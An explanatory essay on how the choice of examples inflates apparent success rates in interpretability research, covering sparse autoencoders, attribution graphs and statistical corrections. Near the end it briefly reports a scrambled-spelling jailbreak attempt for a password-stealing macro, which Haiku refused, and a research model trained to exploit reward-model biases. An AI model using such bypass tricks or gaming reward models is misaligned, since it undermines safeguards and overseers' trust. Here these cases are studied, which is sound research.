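# Success rates and the selection of examples in interpretability papers

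## How interpretability results are produced and where selection enters

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers design a language model's training, but the model learns its own steps for turning a question into an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for those steps in the network's internal activity. They mostly report their findings as examples, such as a few internal units with readable meanings or a diagram of how the model handled one prompt (the text it had to continue).

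A paper might display ten units that are all easy to interpret, including one that is active on legal contracts and another on the names of rivers. The same ten examples could come from a method that usually yields readable units, if the researchers examined twelve and only these were clear, or from one that almost never does, if they examined 4,000.

Examples alone support an existence claim, which says that something happens at least once. A prevalence claim says how common it is, and to assess that a reader needs a success rate, the share of attempted cases in which the method gave an explanation that met a stated standard. The attempted cases are the denominator. The sampling frame is the full list from which the examples came, and it can be much longer than the denominator, as when researchers extract a million units and look at two hundred. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the field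 backs up its causal claims, audits ten publications. Because these were hand-picked, it correctly presents the result as a documented gap and "not a prevalence estimate".

### From raw activity to a labelled diagram

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. A researcher can record all these numbers, which together are the model's activity.

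Interpreting a model's internal activity is hard because many single neurons, the obvious units to study, respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature, which some papers call a "latent", is a direction (a fixed pattern across many numbers) or unit inside the model that is active on some inputs and that researchers propose as standing for a concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that turning a feature up or down should change the model's behaviour in ways that fit the concept.

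The usual tool for finding candidates is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few features out of many. Its encoder takes the activity h at one place in the model and produces a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds h as h ≈ Dz, where each column of D is the direction of one feature. The standard version is trained to minimise ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term rewards features for being meaningful, so a person or another model has to assign meanings afterwards. Features that never, or almost never, activate on the data examined are called dead features, and according to Barez and colleagues they can make up 10 to 50 per cent of a badly tuned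 autoencoder.

Researchers guess what a live feature represents by looking at its feature dashboard, a page of text or image examples that activate it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide interpretability work into decomposing the network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. They add that researchers have often treated descriptions as conclusions when the descriptions were still hypotheses.

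An SAE shows which features are active at one place in a model, but not how earlier features produce later ones. To trace those effects, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). It replaces the model's MLP layers with features that each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add correction terms wherever the CLT's output differs from that of the original MLP layers. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the source feature's activation times a connection weight. An attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt, both between features and on the output.

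One worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". On the order of a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of connections. A pruning program removes the nodes and connections that contribute least, typically reducing the number of nodes about tenfold. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. The researchers then read dashboards, write labels and merge features by hand. For instance, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers merge the three into one box. The finished drawing has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for saying its first letter in the right position, to a box labelled "say DAG".

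To test the drawing, the researchers reverse the activity of one box in the original model and check whether the later boxes and the output change as the arrows indicate. A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), includes a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features in their place, it answered "Sacramento".

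A circuit is a connected set of components said to carry out a particular behaviour. The term is used both for an account of a single prompt, as in an attribution graph, and for an account of a whole task, which researchers check against a dataset of prompts.

### Where something gets chosen

Selection begins when researchers choose a model, a layer and a training run, before they look at any feature. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with anywhere from 300,000 to 30 million features. They disclosed that they switched from the 18-layer model to Haiku for a case study of addition because the patterns were clearer there. The training run also matters. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, so a striking feature from one run may have no counterpart in another. Calculating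 a success rate requires the number of models, layers and runs in which researchers looked for the feature, and that number is missing.

Selection enters next in the choice of which features to show. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this choice unusually clearly. The paper ranked the features of an image model by their average activation on the 50 image patches that activated each one most, and kept the top 100. It then picked a varied set of these for its experiments, including features for landing gear, cockpit regions and biplane struts, and ran the experiments only on each feature's top 50 patches. These steps are reasonable for finding something to study, but each moves the results further from what a typical feature would show. Calculating a success rate would require the number of features before any selection, and the paper would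 need to state whether that number includes dead features. If half the dictionary is dead, the rate per live feature is double the rate per dictionary entry.

Some authors guard against selection bias by showing features they did not pick. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) includes pictures of the first four features in the dictionary, and Ameisen and colleagues show 50 randomly drawn features alongside their case studies.

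Prompts go through a similar filter. Lindsey and colleagues call their highlighted prompts success cases and estimate that about a quarter of the prompts they tried gave satisfying insight. Calculating such a rate requires counting every prompt for which anyone computed a graph, including those dropped after five minutes, and few laboratories are likely to keep that list. Researchers also choose how to word prompts. For example, the addition prompts begin with "calc:" because the smaller model does much better with it. Even a random sample comes from a set that researchers have defined. For one numerical test, Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts at random but kept only those where the model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80 per cent confidence, to filter out "boring" tokens, so the result holds for tokens of that sort.

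A dashboard is itself a selection of inputs, usually those that activate the feature most strongly. Sharkey and colleagues point out that readers project familiar concepts onto these examples, and that the strongest examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. In earlier work on the language model BERT, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Chance alone can also change the interpretation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) drew activating examples for one feature five times and had a language model describe the feature each time. One description was "Biographical information, often including names", and another was "Specific names, places, or technical terms".

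Showing weaker activations helps, but it did not prevent mislabelling in *Circuit Tracing*, whose dashboards run from the strongest examples down towards zero. When the researchers checked addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that they had made numerous mistakes when working from text examples alone. For instance, they had thought a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was for any sum ending in 5. A dashboard doesn't show the full set of inputs that activate a feature, at every strength, or the share of them that fit the label.

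In an attribution graph, the pruning threshold decides what a reader gets to see. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they set them by hand. They also show what moving one does, using another acronym prompt. The completeness score here measures, roughly, how much of the input to the important nodes the surviving features account for:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
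|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The published schematic is often smaller still, because the researchers draw only the parts they find most noteworthy. The drawings leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features that detect that a prompt is a maths problem, so the researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the schematics account for. The unreported figure is the share of the total influence on the output in the unpruned graph that runs through the boxes in the schematic.

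Selection can also enter through the choice of metric. The five descriptions in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* each received several automated scores. A simulation score compares the activations that a language model predicts from the description with the real ones. A detection score measures how well the language model picks out the passages that activate the feature. The description with the best simulation score (0.529) had the worst detection score (0.500), and the one with the worst simulation score (−0.472) tied for the best detection score (0.650). One feature can't show how often such reversals happen, but anyone who picked the score afterwards could have defended either description. Intervention tests also leave room for selection. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried their interventions at a range of layers and used the layer with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues ruled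 out one form of selection by fixing their labels and groupings before they measured the effects of interventions. Readers need to know how many scores and settings the researchers tried.

Last, somebody decides which projects become papers. The denominator at this stage is the number of projects started, which is probably the hardest one to recover. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for a shared platform for the negative results, partial results and replications that "fit outside of papers". Even a careful literature review cannot supply the number of projects started. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) sets a good example by reporting its sampling frame (199 records collected, five overlapping pairs merged, 138 studies included), but every record is work that somebody chose to write up.

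### Illustration, disclosed selection and undisclosed selection

Choosing an example to show what a method or term means is still proper, as long as the argument doesn't depend on the example being typical. The "DAG" prompt, for instance, is mainly used to explain how to build an attribution graph, and an awkward prompt would have made the explanation less clear.

Selection matters when readers take the examples as evidence of how well a method works. Authors can disclose it by stating the rule they used to choose examples and, ideally, how many they chose from. Lindsey and colleagues disclose it in general terms, calling their cases existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) is more exact. One set of dashboards shows all eight features in the study that scored above 0.9 for interpretability and zero for sensitivity (how reliably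 a feature activates on new text of the kind it is supposed to detect). Another shows eight features drawn at random from those within a stated range of scores. The authors also state that each dashboard displays 4 of 15 activating examples. Researchers disagree about whether well-chosen examples are enough to judge a method by, but rules and counts like these at least let readers see how the examples were chosen and from what set.

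Selection is undisclosed when the reader cannot tell how the examples were chosen. This can happen without any intent to mislead, and sometimes the researchers can't tell either. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) tested whether language models make excuses for an agent's wrong actions when asked to explain them. The researchers used 20 cases per model, and they concede that their logs do not record the selection rule well enough to rule out cherry-picking. The headline rate depends on that rule, which can no longer be reconstructed.

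Outsiders can't count on detecting cherry-picking later, either. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies a different kind of explanation, which tells someone such as a rejected loan applicant what change would have reversed the decision. It found that cherry-picked explanations can be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even under strong assumptions about transparency. Rerunning the stated procedure and getting the same output doesn't rule out cherry-picking, because the rerun can't show which alternatives the original researchers looked at and left out.

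## What selected examples can and cannot show

Readers often cannot find out how researchers chose the examples in a paper, so it matters how much evidence an example provides when the selection method is unknown. Some of the people who built the field think a striking enough example is strong evidence. Others think arguing from striking examples has made interpretability methods look better than they are. They disagree less than it seems, because they often have different claims in mind, and simple arithmetic helps to separate those claims.

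### The case for striking examples

The defence of selected examples starts from a comparison with early microscopy. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses this comparison to introduce its study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Microscopes had attracted little scientific interest for about fifty years when Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells changed biology even though it was a qualitative result.

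Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, think a qualitative result deserves trust when it carries a "signal of structure", a pattern that could only come from the object under study, even if nobody yet understands what it reflects. For example, a lens flare can distort a picture, but it can't produce rows of cells. They liken this signal to an informal version of statistical significance. A significance test compares a chosen hypothesis with a null hypothesis, usually that only chance is at work. With a signal of structure, the researcher notices a pattern that nobody predicted and rejects chance because the pattern is too elaborate.

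Olah and Jermyn's main example from neural networks is the curve detector, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to curved edges at one orientation. When Olah, Cammarata and colleagues plotted the connection weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights lay along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. For detectors at other orientations, the pattern rotated to match. Olah and Jermyn accept that people could dispute the interpretation, but they don't think anyone could look at the pattern and conclude that nothing is there. They also think cherry-picking doesn't invalidate such a result. Hooke was showing something real, they write, "even if he looked at hundreds of other things that were uninteresting" and left them out.

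For now, Olah and Jermyn also distrust the obvious alternative to selected examples, which is measurement. They point to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when graphed. Interpretability researchers haven't yet learned which summary numbers to trust, as researchers in established fields have, and they still disagree about whether it makes sense to think of a model in terms of features. Olah and Jermyn describe papers that define a metric, say that it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it carefully. They call this cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's term for work that has the form of science but not the substance. Measuring a metric carefully, with error bars, doesn't show that it tracks the property.

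One research group reported trying a different penalty on feature activity, based on the tanh function, when training sparse autoencoders. The summary statistics looked promising, and the group discovered that they were misleading only when somebody inspected the features.

A related worry is that a single number, though good for choosing between a few known hypotheses, is bad for discovering new ones. However precisely a physicist in the 1800s compared explanations of the Sun's energy, the comparison would not have included nuclear physics, which was still unknown.

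Olah and Jermyn concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. They also concede that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, look highly structured mainly because the original image was. The structure in such a map gives no assurance about the network, so researchers need some other argument or experiment.

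*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors. The researchers drew synthetic curves and checked that the neurons responded only near the expected orientation. They rotated real images and found that as one detector stopped responding, the next one started. They also set weights by hand, using only their understanding of the mechanism, and got an artificial detector that behaved much like the original. Curve detectors are therefore a poor example to cite for the view that a striking picture is enough, since so much other evidence supports them.

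### The case against relying on them

The objection to selected examples also begins with vision models. In 2017 Olah and two colleagues published *Feature Visualization*, an article about synthesising images that strongly activate a chosen neuron. The images on its cover are easy to describe. OpenAI Microscope, a public library of such images for several vision models, let readers look at neurons that nobody had picked for them. Images taken at random from a deep layer of one of these models, Inception-v4, are much murkier, and most are hard to describe.

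This informal comparison involves two different networks, so part of the gap could come from the model or the layer. A proper test would compare hand-picked and random units from the same layer of the same network. Still, it shows that a reader who has seen only the cover image shouldn't assume that it is typical.

Circuits raise a further problem because a network with thousands of neurons and millions of weights contains an enormous number of small subnetworks to choose from. *Zoom In* presented a few of these as coherent circuits without correcting for how many others the researchers had examined or could have examined. If someone searches for neurons whose connections seem to make sense, and then explains why they make sense, the explanation will naturally fit. Researchers can also be selective about tasks. Papers on small, artificial tasks rarely explain why the researchers chose that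 task, so readers can't tell whether the researchers tried several others first and found nothing.

The published circuits may still be right. Even the sharpest critics regard the later work on curve detectors as thorough enough to leave little doubt. They object when people infer from such cases that the methods would work as well on behaviour the researchers hadn't picked.

Selecting examples also affects which methods get developed. Suppose method A gives a beautiful account of 2 per cent of a model's units and nonsense for the rest, while method B gives a plain and correct account of 70 per cent. In a figure with six panels, A looks better. Someone checking a model for a dangerous behaviour would much prefer B, since they can't choose which units the behaviour depends on. If researchers and reviewers judge methods by their best cases, they will tend to keep improving methods like A. This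 is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Similar complaints predate the current work on language models. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structures of neural networks, made the complaint about untested hypotheses that Sharkey and colleagues later repeated. It proposes judging methods by whether they help engineers diagnose and debug real systems. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out that cherry-picking can be unintentional. They compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people project their own ideas onto an inkblot, and warn that a vivid graphic can make people feel they understand something whether or not the graphic is faithful.

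Leavitt and Morcos also separate two assumptions that researchers often leave unchecked: that a method reflects meaningful properties of the model, and that the individual examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate. The signal of structure is an argument for the first assumption in a particular case, but it has no bearing on the second. Hooke's drawing shows that cork has cells, but to learn whether most other materials have them, somebody had to look at other materials and record the ones that didn't.

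### Fitting the evidence to the claim

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers, distinguishes existence claims from claims about prevalence, which he calls systematic claims. One example is enough to prove an existence claim if the result is trustworthy. For any other claim, he advises authors who use qualitative evidence to say how cherry-picked it was and ideally add randomly selected examples.

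To judge whether a result is trustworthy, Nanda wants researchers to ask how surprised they would be if it came from a bug or from noise, and to re-implement important experiments where they can. In exploratory work, where the number of possible hypotheses is vast, Nanda advises scepticism of any result with a p-value above 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.) In support of strict thresholds, Nanda cites a study of 103 replication attempts in psychology, in which 74 per cent of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28 per cent of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

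Researchers should also record which results came before and which came after they formulated the claim. Predictions made in advance are more impressive, though they can still mislead. In one project on a small model, Nanda used abstract algebra to predict which algorithm the network would follow before the key evidence came in. The evidence seemed to agree, but follow-up work by others found that the network was doing something else, which involved the same branch of algebra.

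*Zoom In* makes claims of both kinds. It claims that curve detectors exist in InceptionV1, which is an existence claim, and its seven kinds of evidence support it well. But it also reports that "thousands of hours of studying individual neurons" had persuaded the researchers that the typical neuron, or in some cases the typical direction, is understandable. That is a systematic claim, and three worked examples can't support it. The thousands of hours are better evidence, since the researchers presumably saw their failures as well, but without a tally nobody else can use that experience. Olah and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They warn that the essay may give an "overly rosy picture", describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and call their evidence that the same features form in different models anecdotal.

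The same rules apply to people who collect failures. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on features using public autoencoders for the model Llama 3.1, with 32,768 features per layer. They confirmed that interpretable features exist and that turning them up or down can change the model's output as expected. They also found features with misleading labels. One automatically labelled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens.

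Ronge and colleagues conclude that prominent demonstrations may not be representative, and that the existence of interpretable features doesn't imply that most features are interpretable. They also note that a paper by Marks and colleagues originally advertised demonstrations on "non-cherry-picked tasks of practical value" and dropped the phrase in a 2025 update. These points are fair, but the failures Ronge and colleagues report are also selected cases, so they show that some labels are wrong but not how many. A single failure can still refute a universal claim, and their examples refute the claim that a feature's label is safe to use without checking.

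### What ten good examples imply

It is possible to say roughly how much a set of selected examples tells a reader about the success rate. Suppose that researchers tried a method on n cases, that each case had the same chance r of success, and that the cases were independent. The probability of at least k successes is then

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) · rⁱ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

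where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. If a paper displays ten good examples and gives no other information, then all a reader learns is that there were at least ten successes to display. The table gives the probability of that for several success rates and numbers of attempts.

| True success rate | 20 cases tried | 100 cases tried | 1,000 cases tried |
|---|---|---|---|
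| 1% | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.54 |
| 5% | <0.001 | 0.03 | >0.999 |
| 10% | <0.001 | 0.55 | >0.999 |
| 25% | 0.01 | >0.999 | >0.999 |
| 90% | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 |

With 100 attempts, ten good examples are evidence against a very low success rate. A method that works 5 per cent of the time would have only about a 3 per cent chance of producing that many. But the examples barely distinguish a method that works a quarter of the time from one that works nine times in ten, because both would almost certainly yield at least ten successes. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly one, so a reader who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should still think so afterwards. Better examples wouldn't change this if both methods can produce examples that good. The difference matters in practice because Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they get satisfying attribution graphs about a quarter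 of the time.

The number of attempts matters as much as the number of examples. If researchers tried only 20 cases, ten successes would nearly rule out a success rate as low as 25 per cent. If they tried 1,000, ten successes would be unsurprising even at a rate of 1 per cent. Without knowing the number of attempts, a reader can infer little about the rate. That number could be large, since current autoencoders have tens of thousands of features or more.

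Ten good examples can be strong evidence of a high success rate if they were drawn at random, but almost no evidence of one if they were chosen because they were good. In a random draw, the probability that all ten are good is about one in a million if the true success rate is 25 per cent, and about 35 per cent if it is 90 per cent. Any rate below about 74 per cent would produce ten out of ten less than one time in twenty.

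The formula can overstate how much a set of examples shows, because cases are often not independent. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their labels across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1, including five in a single layer. Ten good examples from a few groups of related features provide less information than ten unrelated ones, even if they were sampled at random.

### How many examples would look good by accident

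So far a success has meant a case that met the researchers' standard, but some cases will meet it by luck. If an autoencoder has 1,000 features, all of them meaningless, and each has a 1 per cent chance of looking coherent by accident, about ten will look coherent, which is enough to fill a figure.

How much this matters depends on how many real features there are. If 250 of the 1,000 are real and look coherent, another seven or eight look coherent by accident, and only about 3 per cent of the coherent-looking features are spurious. If just ten are real, half of the coherent-looking features are accidents. Selected examples are thus least reliable when the method works least well, and readers can't tell from the examples which case applies.

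The same problem appears when researchers search for features that correlate with a given property. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) considers a researcher searching an autoencoder's 32,000 features for those related to positive or negative sentiment. If none were really related to sentiment, about 1,600 would still pass the usual threshold of 0.05, and about 32 would pass Nanda's stricter 0.001. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000016 here. Less severe methods limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The paper uses one of these, Model-X knockoffs, in which each feature must outperform a synthetic copy that resembles it statistically but carries no extra information about the outcome.

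In 2009, neuroscience researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment that fed 300 sentences from film reviews to the language model BERT after replacing all its weights with random values. Several patterns in the model's activity correlated with whether a review was positive, at the 0.05 level, although the network had learned nothing. A correction for multiple tests is expected to remove those correlations.

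Olah and Jermyn have a good reply to this. If N candidates each have a probability q of showing some pattern by accident, the probability that at least one of them does is no more than N × q. With 1,000 candidates and a q of 1 per cent, at least one accident is almost certain. But if the pattern is so elaborate that q is one in a billion, the probability of any accident in 1,000 attempts is at most one in a million. Hooke's unreported failures therefore don't matter, and the curve-detector weights would still count as evidence after a correction for multiple testing. The correction matters for modest correlations and for dashboards that look vaguely coherent, which make up a good deal of interpretability evidence.

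### Structure that comes from somewhere else

The reply depends on q being tiny, and q is always a probability under a particular alternative. Olah and Jermyn mostly have random noise in mind. But something else, such as the structure of the input, can easily produce a pattern that noise cannot. Under that alternative q is close to one, and no correction for the number of attempts will help.

Leavitt and Morcos recount experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which several saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after the researchers reset all of a network's parameters. Many of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked like sensible explanations. A random sample of the maps would have been just as convincing as a cherry-picked one.

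Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder, had a language model describe them, and tested whether the descriptions helped it recognise where the features were active. At the largest model size, features from the random versions scored about as well as features from the trained one. Scores fell to around chance when the researchers gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word's usual representation. One likely explanation is that much of the readable structure was already in the text, and a random network passes it on.

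A tidy dashboard for a feature that is active on one word may well show real structure, but perhaps not anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues did find that features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. This partly supports Olah and Jermyn. The right sort of complexity can be evidence of learning, as long as somebody has checked what an untrained network would show. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends doing this routinely by running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. The harder cases it describes are results that are well above chance but no better than those from the randomised copy.

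A feature can reflect structure that the model did learn and still have the wrong label. The "coff" feature has a perfectly regular pattern of activity, but the pattern isn't about coffee. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a more general point about identifiability, meaning whether the evidence singles out one explanation. Networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so several incompatible accounts can fit the observations equally well. Olah and Jermyn say only that the signal of structure shows something is there. Papers usually also say what it is, and that label needs separate tests.

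### Where the two sides part

Olah and Jermyn's argument supports existence claims. Once researchers have ruled out the input and the method as the source of an elaborate pattern, that single pattern can show that a network contains some kind of structure, regardless of what else they looked at. The argument also justifies using striking cases to decide what to study next. It does not support claims about typical neurons or about how often a method works.

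The critics are right that selected successes cannot establish reliability and that weak evidence needs correcting for the size of the search. But their argument doesn't show that the success rate is low. In the table, ten selected examples are as compatible with a success rate of 90 per cent as with one of 25 per cent.

The remaining disagreement is about what a young field should do while it lacks good metrics. Olah and Jermyn fear that researchers will optimise metrics that don't measure what they're assumed to measure, while the critics worry that a lack of metrics will lead researchers to optimise for the best case. The tanh penalty is a documented example of the problem Olah and Jermyn describe, while the critics' concern rests on an argument about incentives.

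*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, sides with the critics. It argues that a sceptical reader of a single qualitative claim can't tell whether the researcher found a mechanism or fitted a story to noise. It sets numerical thresholds before the analysis so that researchers can't quietly weaken a claim that fails. This revealed that attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how much a component matters, gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects near the end of training. Olah and Jermyn could fairly answer that thresholds only help once researchers know which quantity to set them on, and that exploratory work often has to begin before then.

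Their objection to metrics doesn't extend to counting. A researcher can look through 100 randomly drawn features, judge each one by eye with all the context that a summary statistic would discard, and report that 30 of them made sense. This is still qualitative research, but it gives a success rate, and it would have taken little effort in many of the projects that published only their best cases. The judgements might be too generous, and repeating the exercise on a randomised network would help to show by how much. It is harder to decide how much time to spend on such counts when there are still new kinds of structure to find. That depends on what the results are for. One convincing case may be enough to propose a new object of study, but a developer who wants to use the method to decide whether a model is safe to release needs to know how often it fails.

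## How often circuit tracing gives a usable explanation

Lindsey and colleagues, who developed attribution graphs, estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they say the figure is hard to pin down. This is the best-known success rate for the method. Selected examples can't show whether a method works a quarter of the time or nearly always, so this estimate is better evidence of reliability than all the case studies in the paper.

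### What the one-in-four figure leaves open

The researchers don't say how many prompts their estimate is based on. If they succeeded on five of 20 prompts, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 9 to 49 per cent; if they succeeded on 50 of 200, it would run from about 19 to 32 per cent. Both intervals assume a random sample, but the researchers chose the prompts themselves.

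The researchers' choice of prompts could have pushed the success rate either way. A team that learns which kinds of prompt fail will tend to stop trying them, which raises the rate. But researchers also pick prompts because the behaviour is puzzling, and puzzling behaviour may be harder to explain than the model's handling of ordinary text. The one-quarter rate therefore reflects one team's experience with prompts that interested it, and other teams' rates could be higher or lower.

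Whether a result is "satisfying" is also a judgement. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained analyst can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours. A less experienced analyst might give up on a graph that the team would have solved, or accept an account that the team would have rejected. Readers can't tell how long the team worked on a prompt before counting it as a failure.

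Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In the Dallas example, the graph shows the two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it also has direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step reasoning.

The gap is wider in another of their cases, a model trained to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training. These reward models supposedly scored recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it didn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph contained only a weak path from features about reward-model biases to that answer, and several stronger paths didn't involve those features. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer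 changed to "vegetables". Someone who saw only that intervention might conclude that the bias features were the main cause, when they were one of several influences and not the largest.

The same paper also gives a rate for one of its most striking cases, the planning of rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In one example, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, and suppressing the "rabbit" features could make it write a different line ending in "habit".

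"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" offers two explanations for the half of the poems in which tracing found no planning. The transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not always plan. The observed rate is roughly the share of poems in which the model plans, multiplied by the share of those plans that the tool can detect. A rate of 50 per cent could therefore come from a model that always plans and a tool that detects half of the plans, or from a model that plans half the time and a tool that detects every plan. If both shares were 70 per cent, the rate would be 49 per cent. The poems support the claim that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but the observed rate is weak evidence of how often it does.

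### Why attribution graphs fail

Ameisen and colleagues describe several causes of failure and illustrate most of them with a prompt where that cause created a problem. One is that the cross-layer transcoder doesn't fully reproduce the MLP layers it replaces. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Haiku, even with 30 million features, the error was 21.7 per cent. When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLP layers with the transcoder and didn't correct these errors, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of their filtered test prompts.

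An attribution graph includes the corrections, represented as error nodes, so it always reproduces the model's output exactly. This match is therefore not evidence that the explanation is good. An error node influences later nodes, but it has no inputs and no readable meaning, so a path traced back to one stops there.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph is free of error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit to nodes whose input comes partly from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the words of the prompt. One of their example graphs scores 0.80 for completeness but 0.61 for replacement. The scores differ because losses multiply along a path. If a fifth of the input at every step came from error nodes, a two-step path would lose 36 per cent of its influence and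 a four-step path 59 per cent. This is one reason to prefer cross-layer transcoders, which give shorter paths. On the same prompt, a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

On some prompts, error nodes hide everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for a password-stealing macro, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization to get past the model's safeguards. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They note that a poor reconstruction is unsurprising because the prompt is unlike typical text, but safety testers often need to study such prompts.

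Attention causes a different kind of failure. At each token, a model's attention heads score the earlier tokens and copy information from those with high scores. Ameisen and colleagues take these scores as fixed, so their graphs show what information moved but not why. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a direct connection from the first "Sally" to the answer but not how the model selected that token. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that "B" came from option B but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

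A graph can also leave out the cause of a behavior when the cause is a feature that stayed inactive, because graphs show only active features. Haiku's "can't answer" features, for example, are active by default, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues got around this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active in at least one of the two, even if they were inactive in the other. This works when the researcher already suspects what is missing. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

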